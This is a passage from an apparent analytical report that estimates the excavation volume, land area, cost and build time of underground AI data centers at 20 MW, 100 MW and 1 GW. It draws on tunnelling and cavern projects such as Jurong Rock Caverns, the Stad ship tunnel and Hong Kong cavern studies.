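Builders size cooling and electrical equipment for the worst conditions and add spares. Siemens' design, for instance, lets technicians take any single component out of service without stopping the computers. Epoch AI's assumption that cooling and electrical losses add only 14% to IT load doesn't justify smaller plant rooms, because it is an estimate of energy use for calculating electricity bills.

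### Tunnels, and the size of a cooling pipe

Entrance tunnels take up a larger share of a small site than of a large one, because a 20-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site may both need two, one for normal use and one for emergencies. The cases below assume that each entrance tunnel is 500 metres long with a cross-section of 40 square metres, which is enough for trucks and gives a volume of 20,000 cubic metres. The gigawatt site has six entrance tunnels. Passages and shafts inside each site add 20% to the volume of its rooms.

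Some of this cross-section has to carry water. Nvidia specifies a coolant flow of at least 1.5 litres per minute for each kilowatt. Nvidia's figure applies to the loop that feeds the racks, but the pipes that take the heat outside need a similar flow if their water warms by the same amount. For a gigawatt, the flow is 25 cubic metres per second:

1,000,000 kW × 1.5 litres per minute = 1.5 million litres per minute = 25 m³ per second

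If the water moves at 2.5 metres per second, the pipes need a combined cross-section of 10 square metres in each direction. Four pipes 1.8 metres in diameter would provide that, and the return flow would need four more. With a space 2.5 metres square for each pipe, including room for supports and repairs, the eight pipes would need a tunnel cross-section of 50 square metres, slightly more than one of the six entrance tunnels. A pipe tunnel 1 kilometre long would add only 1–2% to the excavation (all derived). The equipment at each end of the pipes requires far more excavation.

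### Three sites

With the plant on the surface, the three cases work out as follows:

- 20 megawatts: 20,000 × (15 × 8 / 200 + 1.1) × (1 + 1.38) = about 81,000 cubic metres
- 100 megawatts: 100,000 × (15 × 8 / 200 + 1.1) × (1 + 0.44) = about 240,000 cubic metres
- 1 gigawatt: 1,000,000 × (15 × 8 / 200 + 1.1) × (1 + 0.27) = about 2.2 million cubic metres

Moving the plant underground changes g to 3.0. It also lowers t, because the same entrance tunnels now serve larger rooms.

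| IT load | Compute racks | Plant | Rooms | t | Total rock | Rock per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 100 | On the surface | 34,000 m³ | 1.38 | 81,000 m³ | 4,000 m³ |
| 20 MW | 100 | Underground | 72,000 m³ | 0.76 | 130,000 m³ | 6,300 m³ |
| 100 MW | 500 | On the surface | 170,000 m³ | 0.44 | 240,000 m³ | 2,400 m³ |
| 100 MW | 500 | Underground | 360,000 m³ | 0.31 | 470,000 m³ | 4,700 m³ |
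| 1 GW | 5,000 | On the surface | 1.7 million m³ | 0.27 | 2.2 million m³ | 2,200 m³ |
| 1 GW | 5,000 | Underground | 3.6 million m³ | 0.23 | 4.4 million m³ | 4,400 m³ |

All the figures in the table are derived.

The 20-megawatt site is a small job by the standards of heavy construction. Even with its plant underground, it needs slightly less excavation than the ice hockey hall at Gjøvik, where crews removed 140,000 cubic metres of rock. It would also have less capacity than a typical hall on a large campus. Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA’s Vision for AI Factories* describes a surface site with a 1.21-gigawatt supply, made up of 25-megawatt halls.

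A 100-megawatt data center needs 16–31% as much excavation as the 816 plant, where Chinese soldiers removed 1.5 million cubic metres. New caverns with the 816 plant's total volume could hold roughly 320 megawatts with the data center's plant equipment underground, or 680 megawatts with that equipment on the surface (derived).

A gigawatt site would require excavating 9–18% as much rock as crews removed at Baihetan, which suggests that volume alone doesn't keep underground sites small. A state limited to Huawei's machines would have to excavate about twice as much rock to do the same training work.

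### What denser racks save

Racks with more power per square metre reduce only the floor area of the computer halls. StorageReview's *Supermicro Adds NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL4 DCBBS Blueprint* describes one of the densest designs available today. The design fits the same 1,152 chips as the standard Vera Rubin unit into eight compute racks instead of 16, and each rack draws up to 362 kilowatts. The whole unit needs about 3.2 megawatts, or 400 kilowatts per compute rack.

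The cooling equipment shrinks much less. The standard unit has four coolant distribution units, each able to handle up to 1.8 megawatts. The dense version has half as many racks but still has three distribution units.

Nvidia has announced a much denser rack, Rubin Ultra. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that it would draw 600 kilowatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. TrendForce now expects about 660 kilowatts. Some of the extra density comes from moving equipment out of the rack, and TrendForce estimates that one separate power cabinet will serve only one or two racks. The gigawatt estimate for Rubin Ultra therefore allows 20 square metres per rack instead of 15.

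Rubin Ultra's arrival date and the power each rack will draw are both unclear. Its Kyber rack has reportedly been delayed to 2028, which the analyst firm SemiAnalysis blames on problems with a circuit board inside the rack (James 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denies the delay (Tu 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Lockwood examined a newer version of the rack at an Nvidia conference in 2026. It seemed to have half as many chips, and Lockwood could not tell whether it would still draw 600 kilowatts or only 300.

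Many existing racks are less dense than any of these. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes that a gigawatt site on the ground has 8,000 racks of 120 kilowatts each.

| Racks in a gigawatt site | Kilowatts per compute rack | Number of compute racks | Rock with plant on the surface | Rock with plant underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI racks | 120 | About 8,000 | 2.6 million m³ | 4.9 million m³ |
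| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 200 | 5,000 | 2.2 million m³ | 4.4 million m³ |
| Vera Rubin NVL4 | 400 | 2,500 | 1.8 million m³ | 4.1 million m³ |
| Rubin Ultra | 660 | About 1,500 | 1.7 million m³ | 4.0 million m³ |
| Imaginary racks that need no floor | No limit | Not applicable | 1.4 million m³ | 3.7 million m³ |

All the volumes are derived. Replacing Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with Rubin Ultra racks more than triples the power per rack but reduces excavation by only 20% if the plant is on the surface and 10% if it is underground. At least 1.4 million cubic metres would still have to be excavated even if the racks took up no space.

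The saving would be larger if halls took up 65% of an AI data center, as they do in the average data center. Rubin Ultra would then cut the excavation by nearly half with the plant on the surface and by 29% with it underground (derived). A state that expected much denser racks within a few years might then dig a smaller site and wait for them, but it would gain little by waiting if halls took up only a quarter of the building.

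### From volume to site area

A site covers more ground than its caverns because of the rock left between them. If caverns are 25 metres wide and 25 metres high, with 40 metres of rock between neighbours, each metre of cavern length provides 625 cubic metres of space and takes up 65 square metres of ground.

| IT load | Cavern length, plant on the surface | Site area | Cavern length, plant underground | Site area |
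|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 54 m | 0.4 hectares | 115 m | 0.7 hectares |
| 100 MW | 270 m | 1.8 hectares | 580 m | 3.7 hectares |
| 1 GW | 2.7 km | 18 hectares | 5.8 km | 37 hectares |

All the figures are derived, and the areas exclude the entrance tunnels. With its plant underground, the gigawatt site is about the same size as the 38-hectare, 20-cavern layout based on Abilene's floor area.

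A surface campus is far larger. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes a 1,200-acre campus in Texas with a planned IT load of 1.4 gigawatts, or about 350 hectares per gigawatt. It estimates that very dense sites could exceed 2,000 megawatts per square mile, or about 130 hectares per gigawatt. Most of this land has no computers on it. In Nvidia's example, the building covers 14% of the 157-acre site.

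The network limits how far apart the compute caverns can be, because Nvidia allows no more than 500 metres of fibre for the main connections between compute halls. The 20-cavern layout is 1,260 metres wide, so spreading the racks evenly across it would exceed that limit. A builder could put all 5,000 compute racks in four neighbouring caverns, each 250 metres long with three floors, and use the outer caverns for plant. The longest route from corner to corner would then be about 470 metres (derived). This arrangement leaves little room beside the racks for coolant distribution units, so some would have to go on another level.

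The rock in a room-and-pillar mine has already been dug out, but the state still needs enough floor. The same inputs give about 210 square metres of floor per megawatt with the plant on the surface and 450 with it underground. If pillars cover a quarter of the mine, a gigawatt site on one level would spread over 28 or 60 hectares. In a deeper mine where pillars cover half the area, it would need 43 or 90 hectares (all derived).

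### Comparing the estimates with Abilene and Lefdal

These results can be checked against Abilene, but not against Nvidia's building, because the plant-room figure comes from that building. Abilene's eight buildings have about 360,000 square metres of floor for 824 megawatts, or 437 square metres per megawatt. That is about twice the 210 that the formula gives for a site that, like Abilene, keeps its cooling and generating plant outdoors on the surface.

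Abilene's older racks explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from cheap land, which gives a developer in Texas little reason to fit equipment into a smaller building. A builder who pays to excavate every cubic metre has a strong reason to do so. But the formula may also assume too little space for electrical equipment near the racks. If caverns needed as much floor as Abilene, a gigawatt site would require 4.3 million cubic metres even with its plant on the surface (derived), twice the central estimate.

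The formula fits Lefdal better. The Norwegian mine has 120,000 square metres of floor, which by the formula is enough for 270 megawatts with the plant underground, or 560 with it on the surface (derived). The operator's long-term plan is for 400. This is only a plan, but people who know the mine have evidently reached a similar estimate of how many computers it can hold.

### Why plant rooms are the largest uncertainty

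The table changes one input at a time to show which ones matter most. The baseline is the gigawatt site with its plant on the surface, which requires excavating 2.2 million cubic metres of rock.

| Input | Range | Total rock |
|---|---|---|
| Plant rooms, g | 0.5 to 2.2 m³ per kilowatt | 1.4 to 3.5 million m³ |
| Storey height, h | 6 to 10 m | 1.6 to 2.7 million m³ |
| Rack power, p | 660 down to 120 kW | 1.7 to 2.6 million m³ |
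| Floor per rack, a | 6 to 38 m² | 2.0 to 2.6 million m³ |
| Tunnels and shafts, t | 0.15 to 0.5 | 2.0 to 2.6 million m³ |

All the totals are derived. In the row for storey height, the height of the plant rooms changes too. In the row for floor per rack (*a*), Nvidia's building stays the same size, so a larger hall leaves less room for plant. This is why a sixfold difference in floor per rack has so little effect.

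Plant rooms have the widest range, and putting everything underground would extend it to 4.4 million cubic metres. A state could need less plant space if it built beside cold water, because Nvidia's racks can run on coolant at 45°C and the site could do without most of its chillers. A covert project might also accept occasional shutdowns and leave out the spare pumps and transformers that a commercial operator would insist on. A builder who needs constant service at an inland site can do neither.

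At 20 megawatts, the length of the entrance tunnels affects the excavation volume more than the plant rooms do. Two 500-metre tunnels make up half of the excavation when the plant is on the surface. Putting the rooms a kilometre inside the mountain would raise the total from 81,000 to 121,000 cubic metres (derived) without adding rack space.

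## What the digging costs per megawatt

Excavating a gigawatt site would probably cost $0.7–1.3 billion, depending on how much of its cooling and generating equipment goes underground (derived). A complete surface site of that size costs about $38 billion, so digging would be 2–3% of the total cost. The excavation estimate assumes $300 per cubic metre, roughly what Singapore paid for its Jurong Rock Caverns in today's dollars. Other projects and studies suggest prices from $100 to $800 per cubic metre.

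Making the excavated space dry, safe and usable may cost more than digging it. Builders rarely publish prices for that work, so it is the least certain part of the estimate.

### From broken rock to a finished cavern

A European Commission case study on tunneling lists length, cross-section, ground conditions and method among the factors that determine a tunnel's cost. Cross-section makes a large difference. In the early 1980s, the Norwegian Tunnelling Society priced a tunnel of 10 square metres at $600 per metre and one of 70 square metres at $1,200 per metre. These prices covered drilling, blasting, knocking down loose rock, loading and hauling. The small tunnel cost $60 per cubic metre and the large one $17, or about $205 and $60 in today's dollars, adjusted for consumer price inflation.

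Large tunnels are cheaper per cubic metre partly because small and large tunnels both need a cut, the group of closely spaced holes that starts each blasting round and opens a cavity for the remaining rock to break into. A standard cut has 21–25 holes, according to Jakobsen, Grøv and colleagues. Caverns have a further advantage because once crews have opened the top layer, they can blast the layers below much as a quarry does.

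Jakobsen and colleagues used data from 13 recent tunnels to check the models that the Norwegian university NTNU has published since the 1970s for predicting blast design, speed and cost. The data suggest that the current version, from 2007, underestimates the work. For a road tunnel of 80 square metres in medium to poor rock, the model predicts 100–115 charged holes per blast, but crews now need roughly 126–158. They also install more roof support and inject more cement into the rock than they once did. Old prices are therefore too low, even after adjusting for inflation.

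The Stad ship tunnel in western Norway is a better comparison for a cavern than a road tunnel is. It will be 1,700 metres long, 36 metres wide and 50 metres high, and the Norwegian Coastal Administration expects crews to remove about 3 million cubic metres of rock. *Kostnads- og usikkerhetsanalyse Stad skipstunnel* (Nilsen, Ligård and colleagues, 2023) breaks down an official cost estimate from 2020 and restates it in 2022 prices without sales tax.

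| Part of the 2020 estimate | Million kroner | Dollars per cubic metre (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock tunnel: blasting, hauling, roof support, protection from water and frost | 1,137 | 38 |
| Site overhead | 622 | 21 |
| Bridges, guide walls and other structures | 435 | 15 |
| Roads and approach cuts | 307 | 10 |
| Client's costs | 283 | 9 |
| Technical installations | 134 | 4 |
| Other works and land | 98 | 3 |
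| Total | 3,016 | about 100 |

The last column divides each cost by 3 million cubic metres, assuming 10 kroner to the dollar. Work on the rock tunnel makes up only 38% of the total. Site overhead, which covers setting up and running the construction site, costs a little over half as much as the tunnel work. In their own 2023 estimate, Nilsen and colleagues add 25% to the rock tunnel's cost for site overhead, 6% for the contractor's design work and 10% for the client's costs.

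The 2020 estimate was far too low. In June 2026 the Norwegian government's coastal agency awarded the contract for 5.6 billion kroner before tax, or about $190 per cubic metre. AF Gruppen's *Building the world's first ship tunnel* (2026) describes a turnkey contract for a fully equipped tunnel. The whole approved budget, including tax, is 8.588 billion kroner, or about $290 per cubic metre (both dollar figures are derived).

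A permanent concrete lining can cost nearly as much as the excavation. The Civil Engineering and Development Department's *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary* puts excavation and temporary support in the city at HK$1,500–2,000 per cubic metre, or HK$2,500–3,500 with a final concrete lining. The department describes the first range as an upper one, and both exclude site overhead. The study dates from about 2011, so in today's US dollars the ranges are about $280–370 without the lining and $460–650 with it (derived).

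Hong Kong's urban railway builders line their tunnels to keep them watertight. Earlier studies there assumed the Norwegian method of bolts and sprayed concrete, which the department still considers suitable for less critical spaces. A data center could use this cheaper method for its access tunnels and add a lining or a waterproof inner building only where there is electrical equipment.

### Jurong Rock Caverns

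Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns are a useful price example because their volume is in the range a gigawatt data center would need, 2.2–4.4 million cubic metres. The five caverns store crude oil and other liquid hydrocarbons beneath the seabed off Jurong Island. Amberg Engineering, which checked parts of the design, gives an excavated volume of about 3 million cubic metres, a depth of 130 metres and a cost of S$950 million. Lim (2014), reporting for Channel NewsAsia when the caverns opened, gave the volume as 3.5 million cubic metres.

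JTC, the government agency that developed the caverns, began planning in 2001. It says planning and design took six years and construction took nine. The first two caverns opened in 2014, a year later than JTC had planned, and crews finished the other three in 2017.

The budget grew before most of the digging began. Wild Singapore News' *Work on underground oil storage facility to start by year's end* (2009) reports that it had risen from S$700 million to S$890 million after JTC changed the design so that each cavern could operate independently and suit different users. By the end of 2010 it was S$950 million, according to The Business Times' *Subterranean warehouse in Singapore* (2010). Finn Fagervik, writing for the project's managers in the Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Norwegian Rock Caverns* (2016), puts the budget at about S$1 billion.

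That money paid for much more than excavation. Fagervik lists two access shafts, tunnels, equipment above and below ground, and a new jetty for ships. At the 2014 exchange rate, S$950 million was about US$760 million, or $217–253 per cubic metre of rock, which is about $300–350 in today's dollars (derived). The excavation alone must have cost less, but none of these accounts gives a separate price for it.

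Jurong also suggests that the gigawatt estimate may understate the excavation volume a data center would need. Jurong's caverns hold 1.47 million cubic metres, so at least half of the excavated rock came from outside them, mainly from access and operating tunnels and the galleries that carry water around the caverns. The gigawatt estimate assumes that tunnels and shafts add only 23–27% to the volume of the rooms.

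A data center wouldn't need the water galleries, which keep groundwater pressing inward so the oil can't leak out, but it would need passages for cables, pipes and people. Jurong cost about $720 per cubic metre of usable space, rather than of excavated rock, in today's dollars. At that price, the rooms for a gigawatt site would cost $1.2 billion with the plant on the surface and $2.6 billion with it underground (derived). These totals are about twice the central estimate and are reasonable upper figures for a site that needs an unusually large number of tunnels.

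### Why prices differ between sites

| Excavation | Dollars per cubic metre, today's prices (derived) | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian tunnel of 70 m², early 1980s | 60 | Drilling, blasting, loading and hauling |
| Stad, 2020 estimate | 100 | Whole project before tax and contingency, in 2022 prices |
| Stad, 2026 contract | 190 | Design, construction and equipment |
| Stad, 2026 budget | 290 | Whole project with tax |
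| Hong Kong, without lining | 280–370 | Excavation and temporary support |
| Jurong | 300–350 | Caverns, shafts, tunnels, jetty and equipment |
| Hong Kong, with lining | 460–650 | Excavation, support and concrete lining |

Poor rock raises the price by slowing the crews and forcing them to build smaller rooms. The Svalbard seed vault, a store for the world's crop seeds on an Arctic island, is in weak sandstone and mudstone. Its designers planned two caverns 15 metres wide, but reduced the width to 9.5 metres after the rock proved unstable in an access tunnel only 6 metres wide, according to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society. The narrower caverns worked well for seeds. Lowering the roofs also avoided almost as much digging as a third cavern needs.

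It would work less well for computers, because lower roofs leave room for fewer floors. Support and lining would also cost more per cubic metre of space, because a long cavern that is half as wide and half as high has twice as much wall and roof to cover for each cubic metre (derived).

Hong Kong's engineers rate sedimentary and metamorphic rock as poor for caverns because building in it is harder and more expensive. Jurong is in folded and broken sedimentary rock but cost only $300–350 per cubic metre. Its builders changed the layout in 2011 to avoid some of the worst areas.

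The cost of going deeper depends on the landscape. In a mountain, a level tunnel can reach a site under hundreds of metres of rock. On flat ground, crews have to dig ramps or shafts and lift out all the spoil. A ramp that drops 1 metre for every 8 metres of length needs an extra 800 metres to go 100 metres deeper. With a cross-section of 40 square metres, that adds 32,000 cubic metres, or about $10 million at $300 per cubic metre. Two such ramps would add about $1 million per megawatt to a 20-megawatt site, but six would add only $0.06 million per megawatt to a gigawatt site (all derived).

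Wages affect the cost of digging because underground work still needs a lot of labour. Fagervik counts more than 25 million working hours at Jurong by the end of 2015. That is 7–8 hours per cubic metre of rock, though many of those hours went into shafts, equipment and surface works. At that rate, every extra $10 an hour in labour costs would add $70–80 per cubic metre (derived).

Excavation is likely to be cheaper in China. If the 40% discount that ChinaTalk assumes for building a data center there also applied to excavation, a price of $300 per cubic metre would fall to $180 (derived).

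Hauling costs depend on how far the spoil has to go. The Norwegian Coastal Administration expects about 750,000 lorry loads at Stad, or 4 cubic metres of solid rock per load. Assuming a lorry and its driver cost $100 an hour, each extra hour on the round trip adds $25 per cubic metre (derived). A state could afford to scatter its spoil over distant quarries, although the traffic might reveal the project. A project that isn't secret can recover some of the cost. According to Lim, JTC planned to use the rock from Jurong for land reclamation and roads.

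### Three prices for three sites

The estimates below use three prices per cubic metre. The low price, $100, is the 2020 estimate for Stad. The bids there showed that this was unrealistic for Norway, but a builder with cheap labour and good rock might achieve it. The middle price, $300, is the lower end of the range for Jurong. The high price, $800, is the rate for the most expensive lined cavern in the Hong Kong study plus 25% for site overhead.

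| IT load and location of plant | Rock per megawatt | At $100 | At $300 | At $800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW, plant on the surface | 4,000 m³ | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| 20 MW, plant underground | 6,300 m³ | $0.6 million | $1.9 million | $5.0 million |
| 100 MW, plant on the surface | 2,400 m³ | $0.2 million | $0.7 million | $1.9 million |
| 100 MW, plant underground | 4,700 m³ | $0.5 million | $1.4 million | $3.8 million |
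| 1 GW, plant on the surface | 2,200 m³ | $0.2 million | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
| 1 GW, plant underground | 4,400 m³ | $0.4 million | $1.3 million | $3.5 million |

All the costs are derived figures per megawatt of IT load. They are probably too low for the 20-megawatt site, because about half of its excavated rock comes from entrance tunnels when the plant is on the surface, and small tunnels cost more per cubic metre than caverns. A small project also spreads the cost of bringing in machinery and crews over fewer cubic metres.

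Excavation's share of the total cost depends on whether that total includes servers and networking. A surface site costs about $38 million per megawatt with them and $12 million without them. The next table adds the cost of excavation to each figure and shows excavation's share of the total.

| IT load and location of plant | Total used for comparison | At $100 | At $300 | At $800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
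| 20 MW, plant underground | With chips | 1.6% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 20 MW, plant underground | Without chips | 5.0% | 14% | 30% |
| 1 GW, plant on the surface | With chips | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 1 GW, plant on the surface | Without chips | 1.8% | 5.2% | 13% |
| 1 GW, plant underground | With chips | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| 1 GW, plant underground | Without chips | 3.5% | 9.9% | 23% |

All the shares are derived. A state that already had the chips, or had diverted them from other buyers, might care more about the total cost without them. Excavation could then be almost a quarter of that total for a gigawatt site in the worst case here, and a larger share for a small one.

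### What excavation prices leave out

Jurong's price covers little of what makes a space suitable for computers and staff, because an oil cavern can be damp and has few people in it. A data center needs dry rooms, fresh air, smoke extraction, fire barriers and emergency exits. Installing the equipment takes longer when every transformer and cable drum has to come through a few tunnels.

A military site also needs protection against attack. In a 2004 survey of Norwegian practice, the Norwegian Tunnelling Society describes entrances as the normal weak points of an underground defence facility. Builders protect them with blast doors and fit valves that stop a blast from travelling through the air ducts. They may put a whole building or its most delicate equipment on mounts that absorb ground shock. Rock alone usually does not stop the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, so they enclose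 the electronics in metal. Gas filters protect the staff. The society gives no prices for these measures.

The table below gives rough costs for sites with their plant underground. Only the first two rows are based on published prices.

| Cost per megawatt | 20 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation at $300 per cubic metre | $1.9 million | $1.4 million | $1.3 million | Jurong |
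| Waterproof lining | $1.4 million | $1.1 million | $1.0 million | Hong Kong, $230 per cubic metre |
| Slower installation underground | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | Assumption: 15% on $8.6 million of equipment and interior work |
| Ventilation, smoke extraction and fire barriers | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | Assumption |
| Blast and shock protection | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million | Assumption: $20, $40 and $100 million per site |
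| Total | $5.9 million | $4.5 million | $4.0 million | Derived |

The other items together cost about twice as much as the excavation. The lining is probably the easiest cost to reduce, since a builder could leave most tunnels unlined or choose dry rock. Access shafts don't have a separate row because Jurong's price already includes two.

An underground site doesn't need the shell of a surface building, which cost about $2.8 million per megawatt at Abilene, but some of that saving would go on floors and walls inside the caverns. If the owner kept half of the saving, going underground would add about $2.6 million per megawatt to the cost of a gigawatt site, or 7% of the cost of a surface site with chips (derived).

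At Epoch AI's rate for facilities, a digging cost of $4.0 million per megawatt comes to $0.52 million a year, or 6% of the yearly cost of owning and running a megawatt (derived). That would be a modest price for a state that wanted to hide or protect its computers.

### How caverns compare with surface buildings in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's government has studied caverns for decades because the city is short of land. The prices above come from a study by the engineering firm Arup, which recommends data centers among other uses for caverns. The study found that about two-thirds of the territory was highly to moderately suitable for caverns, according to The Register (2013). The department's later *Long-term Strategy for Cavern Development* again includes data centers and cites Bahnhof's site in Stockholm as an example.

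Neither summary compares the cost of a data center in a cavern with that of one on the surface, but both discuss caverns in general. The first study found that a cavern usually costs more to build and run unless the comparison counts the land it frees. According to the later study, cost-effectiveness varies widely from case to case. The Civil Engineering and Development Department (2025) still says that cavern projects usually cost more upfront and take longer than surface projects.

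Land savings can change the result in a crowded city. JTC estimates that Jurong freed about 60 hectares, so Singapore paid roughly S$1,600 for each square metre of land it saved (derived). A state looking for a remote, hidden site would save almost nothing on land, because land there is cheap.

The Hong Kong study also reports that caverns typically use 50–80% less energy for heating and cooling than surface buildings. This saving would not apply to an AI data center. It comes from the rock insulating rooms from the weather, but nearly all the heat in a data center comes from the computers, and insulation makes that heat harder to remove.

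Norwegian experience with sports halls is a little more favourable. According to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society, an underground hall usually costs somewhat more to build than a similar one on the surface, but lower maintenance and energy bills often make up the difference. A sports hall needs much less equipment than a data center, so the extra cost of building it underground is probably smaller.

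### How far costs overrun

Tunneling budgets are unreliable because nobody knows exactly what the rock is like until crews reach it. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society expects estimates to be accurate to within 25% at the feasibility stage and 10% after detailed design. It also admits that a growing number of Norwegian projects had dramatic overruns in the 1990s, partly because of too little ground investigation.

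The estimate for the Stad ship tunnel rose from 1.5 billion kroner in 2013 to 9.4 billion in 2025, before any digging began, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Costs sink ship-tunnel project*. Parliament had approved 4.1 billion in 2021, or 5.3 billion after a later adjustment for prices, according to Baird Maritime's *Norway halts Stad ship tunnel project as costs nearly double*. All three bids were well above the approved amount. The government dropped the project in October 2025, as Tunneling Online's *Norway Abandons Stad Ship Tunnel Project* reports, but the coastal agency awarded the contract eight months later.

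In 2023 the official analysts, Nilsen and colleagues, expected a cost of 5.65 billion kroner including tax, with an 85% chance that it would stay below 7.13 billion. They seem to have been too optimistic, because the approved budget is 20% above the higher figure, though inflation since 2022 explains part of the gap. The analysts named construction work, local conditions and the state of the market as the largest sources of uncertainty. The cost of building rock tunnels in Norway had already risen 44% between 2016 and 2022.

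The increase at Stad from the adjusted 5.3 billion kroner to the approved 8.588 billion was 62%, and the increase at Jurong from S$700 million to S$950 million was 36% (both percentages derived). Two projects are too few for a reliable average, and neither increase came mainly from bad rock discovered during digging. A 50% overrun, about midway between the two, is a reasonable test for the high estimate.

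Raising the high price from $800 to $1,200 per cubic metre would bring excavation for a gigawatt site with its plant underground to $5.3 million per megawatt, or 12% of the project cost including chips and 31% excluding them. Slower installation, ventilation and blast protection would bring the total to $7.0 million per megawatt. For a 20-megawatt site, excavation would cost $7.6 million per megawatt and the total would be $10.2 million, or 21% of the project cost including chips and 46% excluding them (all derived).

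A secret project could overrun by more than an open one. Drilling rigs might attract attention, so the state might investigate less of the rock beforehand. It could not easily invite competing bids, and it might pay extra to keep a small, trusted workforce. Officials could also find it hard to cancel a project that only a few people were allowed to question.

### When the rock would cost as much as the chips

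Servers and networking cost about $26 million per megawatt. Excavating a gigawatt site would cost as much per megawatt only if digging cost $11,800 per cubic metre with the plant on the surface, or $5,900 with it underground. For a 20-megawatt site, the thresholds are $6,500 and $4,100, respectively (all derived). They would be higher with Nvidia's newest and most expensive racks.

None of the projects with a known excavation volume comes close. Baihetan, the Chinese hydropower station, cost $34 billion and required about 25 million cubic metres of excavation. Even counting the whole budget as excavation, including the dam and 16 generators, gives only about $1,360 per cubic metre (derived).

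Cheyenne Mountain is the nearest case. Assuming its chambers average 15 metres in height, its total cost of $1.45 billion in today's dollars works out to about $4,700 per cubic metre, which is above the lowest of the four thresholds. But that total includes 15 steel buildings and the command center's electronics, so the excavation must have cost much less.

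## How long the digging takes

A new cavern for a 100-megawatt data center would probably take three to five years from the first rock surveys to running computers (derived). A surface site of that size takes about 16 to 24 months. The extra wait would cost a company far more than the digging. A state building a hidden site would lose no customers by waiting, but a longer dig would give outsiders more time to notice it.

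### One round of drill and blast

Crews excavate hard rock in rounds. A 100-megawatt site with its plant on the surface would take about 900 rounds, and a gigawatt site more than 7,000 (both derived). Tunnels and Tunnelling lists the steps in a typical round. The hours below are estimates for a rock face of 80 square metres, with one large drilling rig and fairly good rock.

| Step | Work | Hours |
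|---|---|---|
| Drilling | About 140 holes, each a little over 4 m deep | 3 |
| Charging | Loading the holes with explosives | 1.5 |
| Blasting and ventilation | Everyone leaves until fans have cleared the fumes | 1 |
| Clearing the spoil | Loading about 480 m³ of broken rock onto trucks | 4 |
| Scaling | Knocking loose pieces off the roof and walls | 1 |
| Support | Spraying concrete and fixing rock bolts | 4 |
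| Extending services | Moving air ducts, water and power forward | 0.5 |
| Total | The tunnel is 4 m longer, and 320 m³ of solid rock is gone | 15 |

The blast itself takes seconds. More than half of the time goes on clearing the spoil and supporting the new roof.

Rounds are shorter in bad rock because a long one would expose too much roof before anyone could support it. Tunnels and Tunnelling gives a maximum of about 6 metres per round, with 4.6–5.1 metres in good rock, 2–4 in fair rock and 2 or less in poor rock. A 2-metre round halves the drilling and clearing but saves little time on the other steps. It would take about 11.5 hours, so the tunnel would advance about a third more slowly (derived).

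### Why crews dig a cavern from the top down

Crews dig a cavern 25 metres high from the top down, because they couldn't reach the roof to support it if they blasted out the full height at once. They start with a small tunnel along the top, where they check the quality of the rock and whether water is coming in. They widen this tunnel to the full span and bolt the roof while it is still within reach. Then they lower the floor in layers, called benches, and support each new strip of wall before going deeper.

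The top layer of a cavern is slower to dig than the benches below it. On a bench, crews can drill straight down over a wide area, and the roof above them is already supported. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern for the Hyper-Kamiokande* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) describes the cavern for a neutrino detector under a mountain in Japan, which is a dome with a cylinder beneath it. Crews dug the dome in 11 months, at about 4,400 cubic metres a month. They then dug the cylinder in 19 benches at about 12,400 cubic metres a month, nearly three times as fast, even with a stoppage of almost four months (rates derived).

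A wide, low cavern therefore takes longer to dig than a tall one of the same volume. This favours stacking computers on several floors, as in the three-floor caverns assumed for the gigawatt site.

### The build rate

A heading is one rock face at which a crew is digging. The monthly output of a site is

R = n × v × r, up to a limit of C

- R is the rock removed per month, in cubic metres.
- n is the number of headings.
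- v is the volume of rock per round.
- r is the number of rounds per month at each heading.
- C is the most spoil that the tunnels or shafts can carry out in a month.

Crews working 20 hours a day, 25 days a month, could in theory complete 33 rounds of 15 hours each. Breakdowns, test drilling and extra roof support use up much of that time, so 20 rounds is more realistic. At 320 cubic metres per round, one heading produces 6,400 cubic metres a month.

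The limit C depends on how much rock the entrance tunnels can carry. If a lorry carrying 4 cubic metres of solid rock, as at the Stad ship tunnel, leaves an entrance tunnel every five minutes, that tunnel can carry 24,000 cubic metres a month. The gigawatt site's six entrance tunnels could carry 144,000, enough for 22 headings. Two could carry only 48,000, and any crews beyond the seventh would have to wait for lorries (all derived).

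Crews also have to dig the entrance tunnels before they can start on the caverns. At 80 metres a month, a 500-metre tunnel takes a little over six months. The table includes this time.

| IT load | Plant | One heading | Four headings | Twenty headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | On the surface | 19 months | 8 months | No room |
| 20 MW | Underground | 27 months | 10 months | No room |
| 100 MW | On the surface | 44 months | 14 months | No room |
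| 100 MW | Underground | 80 months | 23 months | No room |
| 1 GW | On the surface | 30 years | 7.6 years | 23 months |
| 1 GW | Underground | 59 years | 15 years | 40 months |

All the times are calculated from other figures. The cavern at the 20-megawatt site is only 54–115 metres long, so four crews would get in each other's way. Two crews would need 9 to 13 months to dig it.

A gigawatt site is practical only if crews dig many headings at once. The rock allows this, since side-by-side caverns provide plenty of faces to dig, but each heading needs its own crew and machines.

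### The DUNE caverns in South Dakota

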